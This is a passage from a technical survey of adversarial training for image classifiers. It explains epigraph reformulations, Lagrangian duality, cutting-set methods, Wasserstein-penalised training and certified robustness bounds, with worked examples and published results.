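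If the inner maximum is exact, training on the surrogate can still guarantee robustness, contrary to Robey and colleagues' claim that it "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". When the largest cross-entropy over the perturbation set is below ln 2, or 0.693, the correct class has a probability above one half for every allowed perturbation, so no attack can succeed. The shared loss also gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. The margin-based attack gives a tighter one, which matters most when the loss is large and there are many classes. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the negative margin does, so both attacks have the same maximisers and the objection does not apply.

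The shared loss also simplifies the weight update. By Danskin's theorem, the trainer can ignore how the worst perturbation changes with the weights, because that perturbation maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. A perturbation that maximises the margin does not generally maximise the cross-entropy, so changes in it can affect the trainer's loss to first order. BETA-AT ignores this effect because it holds the perturbation fixed during the weight update.

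## The epigraph form, in which the worst case becomes a constraint

Alternating training recomputes the inner maximum for every weight update. The epigraph form, from optimisation theory, replaces the maximum with constraints. It adds a variable t, requires the loss at every allowed perturbation to be at most t, and minimises t. This problem has the same solutions as the min-max problem, and its constraints can be given Lagrange multipliers.

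### A maximum as a list of constraints

The epigraph of a function f is the set of points on or above its graph, which means all pairs (w, t) with f(w) ≤ t. Minimising f amounts to finding the lowest point of this set:

min over w of f(w) = min over w and t of t, subject to f(w) ≤ t

The two sides agree because, for any fixed w, the smallest t that the constraint allows is f(w) itself.

In adversarial training, f is the robust loss, which is already a maximum. Its constraint splits into one constraint for each perturbation:

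max over u of L(w, x + u, y) ≤ t exactly when L(w, x + u, y) ≤ t for every allowed u

For the proof, suppose first that the maximum is at most t. No perturbation has a loss above the maximum, so every loss is at most t. Now suppose instead that every loss is at most t. The worst perturbation is one of the allowed ones, so its loss, which is the maximum, is at most t as well. (A continuous loss on a norm ball always has a worst perturbation.)

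In the running example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (2, 1) and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the smallest t that satisfies every constraint is 0.313. The value t = 0.3 satisfies the constraint for u = 0, where the loss is 0.127, but violates the one for u = (−0.6, −0.8).

This rewriting is a routine first step in robust optimisation. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, use it to move all the uncertainty into the constraints, leaving a linear objective. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, apply it to adversarial training and point out that the problem no longer has one optimisation nested inside another. The rewriting also removes kinks. For example, |w| has a kink at zero, but the constraints w ≤ t and −w ≤ t are both linear. If the loss is convex in w, every constraint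 is convex in (w, t), whatever shape the loss has as a function of u.

The drawback of the epigraph form is that it has infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation in the norm ball. A problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program.

The whole list sometimes reduces to a single constraint, as it does for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. For the linear classifier, all the constraints hold if the dual-norm formula for the robust loss is at most t. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) built a theory on reductions of this kind. It requires constraints to hold for all data in an uncertainty set, and shows that when the set is an ellipsoid, several important classes of convex problem stay exactly or approximately tractable.

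The epigraph form also does not make the worst perturbation easier to find. If a PGD attack fails to push the loss above t, (w, t) may still violate a constraint.

### One bound or many

With N training examples, there is a choice about what t should bound. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, use one t for the sum of the robust losses. Their method is the stochastic saddle-point dynamical system (SSDS), and its starting point is

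min over w and t of t, subject to Σᵢ [ max over uᵢ of L(w, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) ] ≤ t

The smallest t is N times the average robust loss, so the best weights are the same as before. The constraint still contains the maxima, which SSDS handles by putting another multiplier on the size of each perturbation.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues give each example a bound of its own. For N examples, their problem, which leads to the method called dual adversarial learning (DALE), reads

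min over w and t₁, …, t_N of (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to L(w, xᵢ + u, yᵢ) ≤ tᵢ for every i and every allowed u

Minimizing over t lowers each tᵢ to the robust loss of its example, so the objective is again the average robust loss. When the problem is stated for the whole data distribution, t becomes a function of the input and label.

A third possibility simplifies DALE's problem by using one common t to bound the loss of every example under every perturbation, but this changes the objective. The smallest such t is the largest robust loss in the training set, so training minimises the loss of the hardest example and ignores the average.

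The two objectives can lead to very different weights. Suppose that 99 examples have the robust loss w² and one has (w − 2)². Minimizing the average loss gives w = 0.02, where the one different example has a loss of 3.92 and the others have almost none. Minimizing a common bound on the losses gives w = 1, where all 100 losses equal 1. This reduces the largest loss from 3.92 to 1 but raises the average from 0.04 to 1.

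Whether that is desirable depends on whether the unusual examples are rare but valid or simply mislabelled. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016), analyse training sets that mix typical cases with rare ones, where a few examples can strongly affect performance on new data. They note that if the loss counts errors, a maximum below 1 means the classifier gets every training example right, while an average below 1 means only that it gets at least one right. But they concede that the maximal loss is not robust to outliers. A single mislabelled image could largely determine the weights, and attacking that image would raise its loss further.

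### The condition on the multipliers

In each of these problems, t can take any value and enters the Lagrangian linearly. If its coefficient is not zero, the Lagrangian goes to minus infinity as t moves in one direction. The coefficient must therefore be zero at a saddle point, which fixes the sum of the multipliers.

| What t bounds | Objective | Condition on the multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of robust losses (SSDS) | Sum, or average | λ = 1 |
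| Each example separately (DALE) | Average | They total 1/N for each example |
| All examples in common | Hardest example | They total 1 over all examples |

For SSDS, write S(w) for the sum of the robust losses. The Lagrangian is

t + λ(S(w) − t) = (1 − λ)t + λS(w)

The coefficient of t is 1 − λ, so λ must equal 1, which leaves S(w), the original objective. λ has this value for every network and dataset, but SSDS still treats it as a variable. SSDS changes t by α(λ − 1) at each update, so t can stop changing only when λ = 1. Until then, λ multiplies the gradient in the weight step and acts like a change of learning rate. The convergence theorem of Esfandiari and colleagues assumes that λ is positive at the saddle point, which is always true because λ = 1 there.

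The optimality conditions in the paper's appendix depart from this version of the problem by comparing each example's loss, rather than the sum of the losses, with the shared t. Combined with λ = 1, those conditions force every example's loss to equal t. The sum can then be at most t only if there is one example or all the losses are zero. In proving that a saddle point exists, the paper writes out only the case of one constraint and one uncertainty set, where the discrepancy does not arise.

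With separate bounds, the multipliers do carry information. Suppose for simplicity that the attacker has K candidate perturbations u₁, …, u_K, and write λᵢₖ for the multiplier on example i and candidate k. The Lagrangian is

(1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ + Σᵢ Σₖ λᵢₖ [L(w, xᵢ + uₖ, yᵢ) − tᵢ]

The coefficient of tᵢ is 1/N − Σₖ λᵢₖ, so the multipliers of each example add up to 1/N. Multiplying them by N gives numbers qᵢₖ = Nλᵢₖ that are non-negative and add up to 1, which makes them a probability distribution over the candidates. The terms in tᵢ cancel and leave

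(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ L(w, xᵢ + uₖ, yᵢ)

This is the average expected loss when the attacker draws each perturbation at random from q. For a whole ball of perturbations, the inner sum becomes an integral. Robey, Chamon and colleagues rescale by the probability density of the example instead of by N. DALE trains on samples from an approximation to this distribution.

Maximising over q gives back the robust loss, because a weighted average of losses is never larger than the largest of them. The best q puts weight only on perturbations whose loss equals tᵢ. If several perturbations tie for the worst loss, q can divide the weight among them in any proportion, as with the directional derivative in Danskin's theorem; otherwise the single worst one gets all the weight. The result holds even when the loss is not convex, as in deep networks, because the problem in t is a linear program once the network's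 weights are fixed, and linear programs with a finite solution have no duality gap.

With a common bound, the Lagrangian contains only one t, and its coefficient is 1 − Σᵢ Σₖ λᵢₖ. Setting this coefficient to zero makes the multipliers sum to 1 across the whole training set, so they form a distribution over pairs of an example and a perturbation. An easy example can have zero total weight, whereas with separate bounds each example always has 1/N. In the set of 100 examples above, the odd one has weight 1/2, and the other 99 divide the rest.

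*Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) states the same fact without perturbations: the maximum of N losses equals their largest weighted average, over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. It describes this as an extreme case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within some set. Here the set contains every reweighting.

### Two parabolas

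The smallest example in which a multiplier splits between two constraints is to minimise the larger of w² and (w − 2)². These are the values of (w − u)² for u = 0 and u = 2, so this is the same function that had a duality gap when w and u both ranged between 0 and 1. One can think of a single training example with two possible perturbations. The epigraph form is

min over w and t of t, subject to w² ≤ t and (w − 2)² ≤ t

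The parabolas cross at w = 1, where both equal 1. Since (w − 2)² exceeds 1 to the left of that point and w² exceeds 1 to the right, the solution is w = 1 and t = 1, where both constraints hold with equality.

With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the Lagrangian is

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂)t + λ₁w² + λ₂(w − 2)²

The condition on t gives λ₁ + λ₂ = 1. The derivative in w must also vanish, so 2λ₁w + 2λ₂(w − 2) = 0. At w = 1 this becomes λ₁ = λ₂, so each multiplier is one half. The parabolas have slopes of 2 and −2 at this point, which cancel when weighted equally.

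The multipliers also close the duality gap, which appears when the attacker must choose a single parabola before the trainer chooses w. The trainer then moves to the bottom of that parabola, at w = 0 or w = 2, where the loss is 0. The max-min over single parabolas is therefore 0, while the min-max is 1.

Now let the attacker commit to a mixture, with weight λ on (w − 2)² and 1 − λ on w². The trainer faces the function (1 − λ)w² + λ(w − 2)², which is smallest at w = 2λ. Substituting this value gives

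(1 − λ)(2λ)² + λ(2λ − 2)² = 4λ(1 − λ)[λ + (1 − λ)] = 4λ(1 − λ)

This is 0 when λ is 0 or 1, where only one parabola is used, and it peaks at 1 when λ = 1/2, which closes the gap. Mixing helps an attacker who moves first, because the trainer can no longer get zero loss by moving to the bottom of one parabola. It doesn't help an attacker who moves second and already knows w, since the higher parabola at w is at least as high as any mixture.

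Mixing perturbations closes the gap here because the parabolas are convex in w. If the weight could only be 0 or 2, one of the losses would be 4 whichever value the trainer picked, so the min-max would be 4. The best mixture would still be half and half, but it would guarantee the attacker only 2. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, so a mixture of perturbations may not close the whole gap there either. The result for fixed weights still holds, because in that setting the attacker never moves before the trainer.

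### Adding constraints one at a time

A semi-infinite program may need only a few of its constraints. Mutapcic and Boyd's cutting-set method finds them by alternating between optimisation and worst-case analysis, which they call pessimization:

1. Start with the constraints for the unperturbed data only.
2. Solve the problem with the current list of constraints.
3. Search for the perturbation that violates each constraint most at this solution.
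4. If the largest violation is within a set tolerance, stop. Otherwise, add the violating perturbations to the list and return to step 2.

For the parabolas, take u = 0 as the unperturbed case. With the single constraint w² ≤ t, the solution is w = 0 and t = 0. The search finds that (w − 2)² equals 4 at this solution, which exceeds t, so the method adds the constraint (w − 2)² ≤ t. The next solution, w = 1 and t = 1, satisfies both constraints, and the method stops. The answer would be the same if u could take any value between 0 and 2, because the search would still return u = 2 in the first round, and two of the infinitely many constraints would be enough.

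The method is named for how each new constraint cuts the current solution out of the allowed region while keeping every solution that satisfies all the constraints. Each round uses only some of the constraints, so its optimal value is a lower bound on the robust optimum. If a round's solution satisfies all the constraints, it is optimal for the full problem.

Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds. Suppose the violation in some round is more than V, and no constraint function changes by more than G per unit of distance in the variables. Every later solution has to satisfy the constraint just added, so it must lie more than V/G away from that round's solution. With n variables in a ball of radius R, at most (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ points can be that far apart. (The printed bound lacks the factor of 2, because the proof uses a ball's diameter where its volume formula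 needs the radius.) The bound grows exponentially with n, so it is too large to be useful for a network with millions of weights. In practice they typically needed about ten rounds.

Convexity matters only for making step 2 solvable, and the proof doesn't use it. The proof does require the search in step 3 to be exact. An approximate search underestimates the violation and can stop the method too early, so the solution may not be robust. For perturbations confined to a box, Mutapcic and Boyd suggested a simple approximate search that takes the same step as FGSM, five years before Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM for neural networks. They also suggested using this step to start a local search, or running local searches from several random points, as PGD with restarts does.

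One of their applications shows how much performance a robust solution can give up when nothing is perturbed. They chose weights for 40 antennas to suppress signals from unwanted directions, with a single t bounding the gain in all those directions. The design for exactly known antenna positions reduced the unwanted gain to 0.0026, compared with at least 1 in the wanted direction, but it was extremely sensitive to position errors. The robust design allowed for errors of up to 0.03 wavelengths in each coordinate. Its unwanted gain was 0.205 at the nominal positions and 0.212 at the worst ones. The method took 20 rounds.

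### What adversarial training discards

Like the cutting-set method, ordinary adversarial training alternates between searching for bad perturbations and optimising the weights, but it uses each perturbation for one update and then discards it. It also takes only a single gradient step each time, whereas the cutting-set method solves the whole problem again.

On the two parabolas, this prevents the weight from settling. At w = 1 the attack returns only one of them, so the update moves the weight away from the optimum, as it did for |w|. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, w ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 1.11, where the worst loss is 1.23, compared with the optimal 1. Each parabola gets half the updates, which matches its multiplier of one half, but no single step uses both.

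Mutapcic and Boyd tried a milder form of forgetting, in which they kept at most 250 perturbed constraints at a time and dropped the least violated. On a test problem with 50 variables and 100 uncertain constraints, convergence became slower and more erratic, but the method still reached the known optimum. This result is mildly encouraging for adversarial training, although the problem was convex and the solver used hundreds of stored constraints at once.

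Esfandiari and colleagues mention an older practice of adding adversarial examples to the training set and training the network on the enlarged set. This keeps the old perturbations but averages the losses of all the stored versions of an image, including those that have become harmless. With constraints, by contrast, only the version with the largest loss counts, and the multipliers on the others are zero.

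The main reason for discarding perturbations is that keeping them would take too much computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so storing one perturbation per image from each of 100 epochs would create 5 million constraints, and every round of the cutting-set method would train the network to completion on all of them. The same difficulty arises in convex problems. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) notes that each full solve takes at least as much work as solving the problem without uncertainty, and that repeating it can be prohibitive. It replaces both the full solve and the exact worst-case search with gradient-type steps that take little computation.

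*First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) also objects that existing methods can produce excessively large problems. It instead uses first-order steps to approach the saddle point of a Lagrangian. SSDS takes a similar approach for neural networks. It stores one perturbation per training image, keeps it between epochs, and adjusts it as the weights change.

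## A multiplier on the size of the perturbation

The epigraph form does not make the worst perturbation any easier to find. A multiplier on the perturbation budget changes the search by letting the attacker exceed the budget at a penalty. For any nonnegative multiplier, the maximum of the penalized loss is an upper bound on the robust loss, whereas a PGD attack gives a lower bound.

### An upper bound from any multiplier

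Write the budget as a constraint h(u) ≤ 0, for instance with h(u) = ‖u‖ − ε. The inner problem for one example is to maximise L(w, x + u, y) over all u that satisfy this constraint. With a budget multiplier v ≥ 0, its Lagrangian is

L(w, x + u, y) − v h(u)

The minus sign makes a perturbation that exceeds the budget less attractive to the attacker. Let D(v) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all u, with no limit on their size. Then for every v ≥ 0,

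max over h(u) ≤ 0 of L(w, x + u, y) ≤ D(v)

Any allowed u has h(u) ≤ 0, so the term −v h(u) is zero or positive. The loss at u is therefore at most the Lagrangian at u, which is at most D(v). This is weak duality, and it holds whatever the shape of the loss.

The best bound of this kind is the minimum of D(v) over v ≥ 0. That search is easy because D is a maximum of functions that are linear in v, and is therefore convex. With one multiplier per example, the whole training problem becomes

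min over w and v₁, …, v_N ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ max over u of [L(w, xᵢ + u, yᵢ) − vᵢ h(u)]

If the remaining maximum over u has a closed form, the problem is an ordinary minimisation over w and the multipliers together. Its value is at least that of the original min-max problem, so a small value proves that the classifier is robust on the training set. This proof requires the true maximum over u, because a gradient search that stops at a local maximum can return a value above or below the robust loss.

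### Two Lagrangians for the same ball

In the running example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (2, 1) and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the true maximum is 0.313. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) uses the same formula for any decreasing loss of a linear classifier and lets each example have its own budget. To compute the dual value, we only need to consider perturbations that point directly against w, because these raise the loss most for a given length s. They lower the margin to 2 − s, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(s−2)) and the Lagrangian depends on the perturbation only through s.

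Take h(u) = ‖u‖ − 1 first. The Lagrangian is

ln(1 + e^(s−2)) − v(s − 1)

The slope of the loss rises towards 1 as s grows but never reaches it. If v is below 1, the loss eventually grows faster than the penalty, so D(v) is infinite. If v is 1 or more, the Lagrangian decreases as s grows, so its maximum is 0.127 + v, at s = 0. This is smallest at v = 1, which gives a dual value of 1.127 and a duality gap of 0.814.

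Now write the same disc as h(u) = ‖u‖² − 1. The Lagrangian becomes

ln(1 + e^(s−2)) − v(s² − 1)

The Lagrangian's derivative in s is e^(s−2)/(1 + e^(s−2)) − 2vs. At s = 1 the first term is 0.269, so the derivative is zero there if v = 0.134. The second derivative of the loss is at most 0.25, and the penalty term subtracts 2v = 0.269 from it, so the Lagrangian is concave and s = 1 is its global maximum. The penalty term is zero at s = 1, so the dual value equals the loss there, 0.313, and there is no duality gap.

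Constraints on the length and on the squared length allow exactly the same perturbations, but their penalties differ in curvature. A convex loss minus a penalty linear in the length s is still convex, so its largest value lies at s = 0 or infinity, never at the budget. The squared penalty has enough curvature to outweigh that of the loss.

A graph of the worst loss against the budget shows the same thing. The dual value is the height of the lowest concave function on or above this graph. With length on the horizontal axis, the graph is convex and that function is the line 0.127 + s. With squared length on the axis, the graph is already concave, so the dual value equals the worst loss.

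Squaring the norm does not always remove the gap. Multiplying the weights by ten, to (6, 8), makes the clean margin 20 and the worst margin 10, so the true robust loss is about 0.00005.

- With the plain norm, v must be at least ‖w‖₂ = 10, and the dual value is the clean loss plus ε‖w‖₂, which is about 10. Minimising this bound is ordinary regularised logistic regression, with the penalty outside the loss.
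- With the squared norm, the dual value is about 1.25. At v = 1.25, a perturbation of length 4 causes a loss of 20 and pays 1.25 × 16 = 20 for it, so it ties with no perturbation at all. Any lower charge would make the long perturbation worthwhile.

### What the dual value measures

The dual value is also the exact optimal value of a different problem, in which the attacker may choose perturbations at random and the budget limits only their average size. With weights (6, 8) and a budget on squared length, the attacker can leave the input alone with probability 15/16 and move it by 4 with probability 1/16. The average squared length is then 16/16 = 1, and the average loss is 20/16 = 1.25. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a budget on length, the attacker can move the input by 1/p with a small probability p. The average length stays at 1, and the average loss approaches 0.127 + 1 as p shrinks.

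Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from this problem. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving one onto the other, given a cost c for moving a single point. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within that distance of the data. For a continuous loss and cost, they state the duality

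max over the Wasserstein ball of the expected loss = min over v ≥ 0 of { vρ + average over the data of max over u of [L(w, x + u, y) − v c(u)] }

The equality holds even when the loss is not concave in u, because a distribution can split one example between several perturbations, as q does in the epigraph form. There is a single v for the whole dataset, so the attacker can use much of the budget on a few vulnerable examples and none on the rest.

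If the cost is the squared ℓ2 norm and ρ = ε², the Wasserstein ball includes every dataset in which each example has moved by at most ε, so the worst expected loss over the ball is at least the average robust loss. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier work turned Wasserstein problems into regularised training for a limited class of convex losses and costs. The penalty ε‖w‖₂ above is one example. Their own method covers non-convex losses, including those of deep networks, but gives up control over ρ.

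### Training with a fixed multiplier

They fix v in advance and never optimise it. The attacker then maximises

L(w, x + u, y) − v‖u‖²

by gradient ascent, with no projection. Such a penalised attack does not have a set size, because the length of the perturbation depends on how much damage each unit of cost buys. In the running example with v = 0.134, the attack moves an input with a clean margin of 2 by exactly 1. It moves an input on the decision boundary by about 3.6 and one with a margin of 4 by only 0.07. Sinha and colleagues also use the penalised attack for testing, where they lower v until the model misclassifies the image.

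Their training method, which they call WRM, is the usual alternation with this attack in place of PGD. The attack starts from the unperturbed input and takes 15 steps in their experiments. What the charge adds is a condition under which the attack provably works. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K per unit of distance. The charge v‖u‖² subtracts a curvature of 2v in every direction, so if 2v > K, the penalised loss is strongly concave in u. It then has a single maximum, and the error of gradient ascent shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. (The paper states the condition as v ≥ K, for a cost scaled to have a curvature of at least 1.)

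Strong concavity also rules out the ties between maximisers that can make a weight update raise the robust loss, so a small enough step lowers the penalised loss. Sinha and colleagues prove that the maximiser moves smoothly as the weights change, and use this to derive a convergence rate when the loss is not convex in the weights. After T updates, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√T, plus a fixed term that reflects the error in the inner maximisation. The result guarantees reaching a stationary point, which may not be the best set of weights.

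The condition excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump where a unit's input crosses zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

The condition also limits the method to small perturbations. For the linear classifier with logistic loss, K is ‖w‖₂²/4. With weights (0.6, 0.8), K is 0.25, so any v above 0.125 is enough, and the condition covers every budget below 2, the distance at which the classifier's answer flips. With weights (6, 8), K is 25 and v must exceed 12.5. With v that large, the best perturbation is shorter than a billionth, so the condition's guarantee for this classifier covers only tiny perturbations.

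An ℓ∞ budget causes another problem because the squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest coordinate. Slightly changing a smaller coordinate does not change the penalty, so the penalty adds no curvature in that direction. Sinha and colleagues used a heuristic for this case, without the convergence guarantee.

### The certificate and the experiments

A fixed v still gives an upper bound for every radius ρ, because weak duality holds for any multiplier. Sinha and colleagues call this bound a certificate:

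worst expected loss at radius ρ ≤ vρ + average penalised loss + statistical error

The last term accounts for measuring the average on a sample, so the bound holds with high probability for the whole population. Without that term, the certificate for the running example at v = 0.134 is 0.179 + 0.134ρ. It equals the true value of 0.313 at ρ = 1, the squared length of the perturbation that the attack finds. At ρ = 0.25 the certificate is 0.212 and the true value is 0.201, and at ρ = 4 they are 0.717 and 0.693.

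For deep networks the statistical error can be very large, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may make the bound useless where security matters. The version of the bound for a given set of test examples has no such error term, but it still bounds only an average loss and does not identify which images are safe.

The main experiment with WRM used MNIST and a convolutional network with ELU units. All the networks, including one trained in the ordinary way, reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, WRM had lower error than networks trained with FGSM, an iterated FGSM or PGD at a matching ℓ2 budget. WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the other adversarial methods.

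The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data in this experiment. For the remaining 2%, the attack may have missed the maximum, so the certificate is not a complete proof for this network. The plots that compare the certificate with test losses also leave out the statistical error. When Sinha and colleagues halved v, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data and the methods became harder to tell apart. WRM did better than networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks when perturbations were imperceptible, but worse when they were large. Sinha and colleagues call WRM "another heuristic" for large budgets.

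They also applied the penalty to reinforcement learning, in a simulation where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary shifted the system's next state and was penalized for doing so. The robust agent trained this way and an ordinary agent both lasted about 400 steps in the original simulation. With a pole twice as heavy, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With gravity five times as strong, they lasted 398.5 and 189.8 steps. The robust agent had never trained on these changes. However, the problem was small enough to store in a table, so the results provide little evidence about deep networks.

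### A dual bound for a whole ReLU network

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) relaxes the ReLU network as well as the budget. It considers the set of final-layer scores that allowed perturbations can produce. This set is not convex, so the paper encloses it in a larger convex set. If no point in the larger set changes the prediction, no allowed perturbation does either.

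The relaxation works unit by unit. A ReLU unit turns its input s into z = max(0, s). Suppose that s is known to lie between a and b. If both are positive, then z = s, and if both are negative, z = 0. If a is negative and b positive, Wong and Kolter replace the bent line by a triangle:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ b(s − a)/(b − a)

For a unit with a = −1 and b = 3, an input of 0 should give 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. For each wrong class, a linear program minimises the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score over this larger set. If every minimum is positive, the example is provably safe.

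Solving such a program for every example would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use its dual, where any feasible set of multipliers gives a valid bound on the score difference. They show that a single backward pass, much like backpropagation, produces feasible multipliers. The pass starts from −1 at the correct class and +1 at the wrong one. It blocks the signal at units that are always off, leaves it unchanged at units that are always on, and can multiply it by b/(b − a) at the uncertain ones. If g is the signal that reaches the input, the bound is

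score difference ≥ −g·x − ε‖g‖₁ − (bias terms) + Σ aⱼ max(gⱼ, 0)

where gⱼ is the signal leaving uncertain unit j. The term ε‖g‖₁ is the penalty from the linear case under an ℓ∞ budget, with g in place of the weights. For another norm, the dual norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

A network with two hidden units illustrates the calculation. Let the perturbation u be a single number between −1 and 1, let the units compute z₁ = max(0, 1 + 2u) and z₂ = max(0, 1 − 2u), and let the score difference be 4 − z₁ − z₂. The true minimum is 1, at u = 1 or u = −1. Both units have inputs between −1 and 3, so the backward pass multiplies each signal by 0.75. The two signals reach the input as 1.5 and −1.5 and cancel, so ε‖g‖₁ is zero. The bias terms contribute 4 − 1.5 and the last sum contributes −1.5, so the bound is 1, which equals the true minimum. For larger networks, the bound is usually below the true minimum.

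The limits a and b come from the same method, applied one layer at a time. Training then minimises the cross-entropy computed from the lower bounds, which Wong and Kolter prove is an upper bound on the robust loss. Every step of the computation is differentiable, so a standard optimiser can minimise this cross-entropy.

Wong and Kolter report a robust error bound for each trained network, meaning the share of test examples that lack a proof of safety. The true error under the strongest possible attack lies between the PGD error and this bound.

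| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean error | PGD error | Robust error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| Street-view digits | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the street-view digits, with a bound of 42.09%.) For an ordinary MNIST network with a clean error of 1.07%, the bound was 100%. The relaxation is thus loose on networks in general, and training makes it tight by choosing weights that suit it. On Fashion-MNIST, this training more than doubled the clean error, from 9.36% to 21.73%.

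Wong and Kolter's results are now of historical interest. The only other MNIST bound they cite, from concurrent work, was 35%, but training their own small network took about five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their procedure passes a separate signal through the network for every input dimension and every uncertain unit, which they called completely infeasible for ImageNet.

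### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Work on this approach, now called certified training, has mostly moved to a simpler and looser bound, interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit and passes these intervals from layer to layer. In the two-unit network above, z₁ and z₂ can each be as large as 3, so IBP gives a lower bound of 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 on the score difference. This bound is loose because it does not account for the fact that no single u makes both units large.

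Networks trained with this loose bound still reach better certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a verifier proves correct and safe. One explanation, given in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. A smaller duality gap for fixed weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a bound is a good training objective.

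The leading methods train on a combination of the interval bound and the loss under a PGD attack. This combination is not a valid bound on the robust loss, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. It can be a weighted average, which lies between a lower and an upper bound on the robust loss, and whose weight controls how much clean accuracy the network loses. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one. The table compares AD-CERT with plain IBP.

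| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

At the small budgets on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a harder set of small photographs), the mixed objective gains more than 8 percentage points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gains about half a point, and SortNet, a network with a specialised architecture, reaches 40.39%.

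Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, doubt that even these gains are as large as they look. They tuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared the range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that each could reach. Older methods did much better than their published results, one by nearly 6 percentage points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, achieved some of the best trade-offs, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

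They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every trade-off curve got worse. Most of the earlier results that Melis and colleagues use for comparison, including the IBP figures above, come from a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues name as an example of this practice.

Provable robustness still comes with much lower accuracy at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network that AD-CERT imitates has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.69% and 36.69% for the AD-CERT network. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images for the adversarially trained network within 1,000 seconds each, while it certified 35.84% of all test images for the AD-CERT network, almost as many as survived the attack.

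### Two-layer networks as convex programs

For networks with one hidden layer, some researchers have removed the non-convexity in the weights as well. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that ordinary training of such a ReLU network, with a penalty on the size of the weights, has the same optimal value as a convex program if the network is wide enough. On a fixed dataset, each hidden unit is on for some examples and off for others. Once this activation pattern is fixed, the unit's output is linear in its weights. The convex program gives every possible pattern its own weight vectors and constrains them to be consistent with it.

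Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, extend the program to adversarial training. They require each unit to keep its activation pattern under every allowed perturbation. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means that the input to the unit at each training example must be at least ε‖a‖₁ away from zero, where a is the unit's weight vector. The network is then linear in u within each example's perturbation set, so the inner maximum of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), has the same closed form as for a linear classifier:

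worst hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(θ·x) + ε‖θ‖₁)

where θ collects the weights of the units that are on for that example.

The resulting program is convex but gives only an upper bound on the original min-max problem, because the requirement excludes some useful networks. For x = (2, 1) and ε = 1, a unit with weights (−1, 1) has input −1 without a perturbation, and a perturbation can move that input anywhere from −3 to 1. The program excludes this unit because a perturbation could switch it on. Bai and colleagues prove an equivalence only between two forms of the restricted problem, before and after solving the inner maximum.

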